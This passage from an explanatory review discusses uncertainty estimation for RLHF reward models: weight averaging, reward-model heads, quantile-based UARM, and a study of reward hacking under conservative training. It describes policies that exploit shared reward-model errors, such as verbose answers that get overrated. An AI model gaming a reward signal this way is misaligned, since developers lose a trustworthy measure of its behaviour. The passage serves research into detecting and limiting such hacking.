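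Adapters can change how every layer processes an answer, so they allow more variety than heads. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, for text prediction, adapters still disagree much less than fully fine-tuned copies. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that research on adapter ensembles of reward models has varied only the fine-tuning.

WARM, introduced by Ramé and colleagues in 2024, averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into one network, so scoring an answer takes a single pass. But the merged network gives only one score, which leaves no disagreement to penalize. The method also requires the members to be similar, because loss rises along the straight line between the weights of independently trained networks. Weight averaging may therefore suit fine-tuned copies of one network, but it can't easily use the variety that comes from separate pretraining.

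### Newer methods, and how far the tests go

*RewardUQ* compared multi-layer heads, adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian linear head, which puts a Laplace approximation over the final layer of one reward model. It used networks with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters from Qwen3, a family of public language models, but tested adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion. The three training datasets contained 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each.

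Each method gives an answer a range of plausible scores. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two answers don't overlap. Let $T$ be the share of comparisons that a method gets right, $C_T$ the share it gets right with confidence, and $C_F$ the share it gets wrong with confidence. The ranking score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2(1-T)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-T)+0.2T}.$$

Suppose a method gets 80% right, 50% with confidence, and is confidently wrong on 5%. It scores 0.46. If the confident mistakes double to 10%, the score falls to 0.32.

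The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the multi-layer heads beat it on one of the three datasets. The network's size and initial weights mattered more than the method. Heads on a frozen backbone did much better when the backbone had already been fine-tuned as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. With an ordinary language model as the backbone, adapters and dropout did better than the heads.

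These tests used a fixed set of answers and no reinforcement learning, in order to isolate the quality of the estimates. The ranking is therefore only limited evidence about reward hacking. Starting all members from the same reward model raises their accuracy, but they also inherit the mistakes that model learned from its 26 million comparisons. A policy trained against them could exploit those mistakes even if the members scored well on the benchmark.

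Another way to avoid the cost of an ensemble is to train one reward model to predict a range. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, call their version UARM. Their reward model learns several quantiles of the rating that an answer might receive. For a quantile $\tau$, the loss on an error $u$ (the actual rating minus the prediction) is

$$\tau\max(0,u) + (1-\tau)\max(0,-u).$$

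When $\tau$ is 0.9, the loss for predicting too low is nine times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount. The best prediction is then a value that the rating exceeds only 10% of the time. The researchers adjust the width of the predicted ranges on held-out data until the ranges contain about 90% of the actual ratings.

They designed the ranges for a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their illustration, a verbose answer wrongly receives a score of 20, which raises the average of four answers to 9. A good answer with a score of 8 now falls below the average, so training makes it less likely. UARM multiplies each answer's influence by

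$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where the noise variance comes from the width of that answer's range, and the signal variance is what remains of the group's variance after subtracting the average noise. An answer with a very wide range therefore has little effect.

On three datasets, Pan and colleagues measured how well each method predicted ratings for the half of the answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty. UARM explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation in ratings, compared with 40%, 63% and 88% for a deep ensemble. The test doesn't separate better predictions from better uncertainty estimates, so a high score could come from either.

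The UARM abstract also claims that the method reduces reward hacking, but the reported experiments include no reinforcement learning, and the paper leaves a broader evaluation to future work. There is also reason to doubt the claim, because the guarantee about the ranges assumes that new answers resemble the held-out data, which stops being true as a policy changes. The ranges mainly describe how much ratings vary for similar answers, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If a reward model has learned to give long answers consistently high scores, its range for a very long answer could be narrow and wrong.

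Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, did optimize against an ensemble. They first used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter policy at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly training kept the policy near its initial behavior. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems, using the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. The total gap between growth in this reward and growth in correct answers was 31.1 for the least conservative policy, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. The ensemble's average disagreement also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09.

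The evidence that conservative training makes later reward hacking worse is weak, though if the effect is real, developers who treat such training as a safety measure are making a mistake. The paper reports results for only three settings, which would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and it reports no repeated runs. The damage measure counts only the moments when the reward grew faster than accuracy, although the gap was negative most of the time and reached about −3 million for the least conservative policy. Such extreme values suggest that dividing by a starting score near zero distorted the measure.

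Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also has problems. They argue that conservative training makes answers less varied, which leaves the policy fewer ways to genuinely improve. But their proof implies the opposite, and the measured variety was almost the same in all three policies. The experiment also used the ensemble's mean, so it doesn't show whether penalizing disagreement would have reduced the damage.

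### The price of pessimism

A pessimistic rule penalizes every answer on which the reward models disagree, including good answers that are merely unusual. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer D in a style that rarely appears in the preference data. Two of the three reward models rate it highly, at 6.0 and 5.0, but the third gives it only 2.0. D contrasts with C, the worthless answer that all three models overrate.

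| Answer | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Worthless | 4.00 | 3.9 | 4.00 |
| D | Excellent | 4.33 | 2.0 | 2.89 |

The mean selects D, while both pessimistic rules select C. Pessimism favors whatever the members agree on, and that includes the errors they share.

How much taking the minimum score hurts performance depends on the reward models. In the best-of-$n$ tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, the separately pretrained ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models won 81.6% of comparisons on the assistant task using the mean score and 79.2% using the minimum. A single model won 77.9%, so the minimum lost about two thirds of the ensemble's advantage. On Reddit summaries, it lost about a third. But with the smallest reward models, the minimum was slightly better than the mean on Reddit summaries, and subtracting the standard deviation was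 better still. Pessimistic scoring seems most useful when the individual reward models are unreliable.

The weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found makes this drawback harder to avoid. If disagreement is a poor guide to which scores are wrong, a strong penalty will reject many answers that the reward models had scored correctly. The penalty can also keep the reward models uncertain, because a policy that learns to avoid unusual answers stops producing them, so people never compare them and the reward models never learn whether they were good.

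Developers can send answers with high disagreement to human reviewers instead of penalizing them. D would then avoid the penalty, but the reviewers would have to label some answers. To find C, they would also need to read high-scoring answers on which the reward models agree, and developers would need to watch for simple changes such as a sudden rise in answer length or in the number of lists.
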